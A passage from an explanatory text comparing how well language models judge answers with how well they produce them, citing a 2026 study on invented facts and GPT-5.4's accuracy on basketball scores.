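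How well the judge performed also depended on which model had written the solution. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions.

### Checking facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. The models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it, and during later training on unrelated facts they kept the first ability better than the second. These findings conflict with the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions, which suggest that judging a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

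A similar difference appears in much larger models. GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for the results of basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. If guessing is rated 0 and perfect performance 1, the model rates 0.68 for judging and about 0.50 for answering. This comparison is better evidence than a selection gain that a model judges answers better than it produces them, because it measures the two abilities separately on the same facts.

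It does not contradict the results on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong candidates themselves, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing. A judge also can't select a right answer that the model never gives. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, even a perfect judge can only reject it, and the gap on that question is zero. A model can therefore judge better than it answers and still have no verdict gain. The tie-breaking judge, in contrast, produced a verdict gain without judging well.

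Models can also be better at answering than at judging. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer when asked directly. When asked to judge answers, they accepted the new one but often still accepted the old one.
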